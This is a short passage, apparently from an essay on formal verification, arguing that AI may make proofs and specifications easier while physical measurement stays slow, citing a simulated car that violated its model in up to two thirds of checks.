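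So writing specifications seems likely to get easier too, although more slowly than proving them. AI seems less likely to make the physical measurements easier. On the fastest course in the waypoint study, the simulated car violated its model in up to two thirds of the checks. AI could quickly prove a new theorem with a wider tolerance, but engineers would have to drive the car to find out how wide it needs to be.
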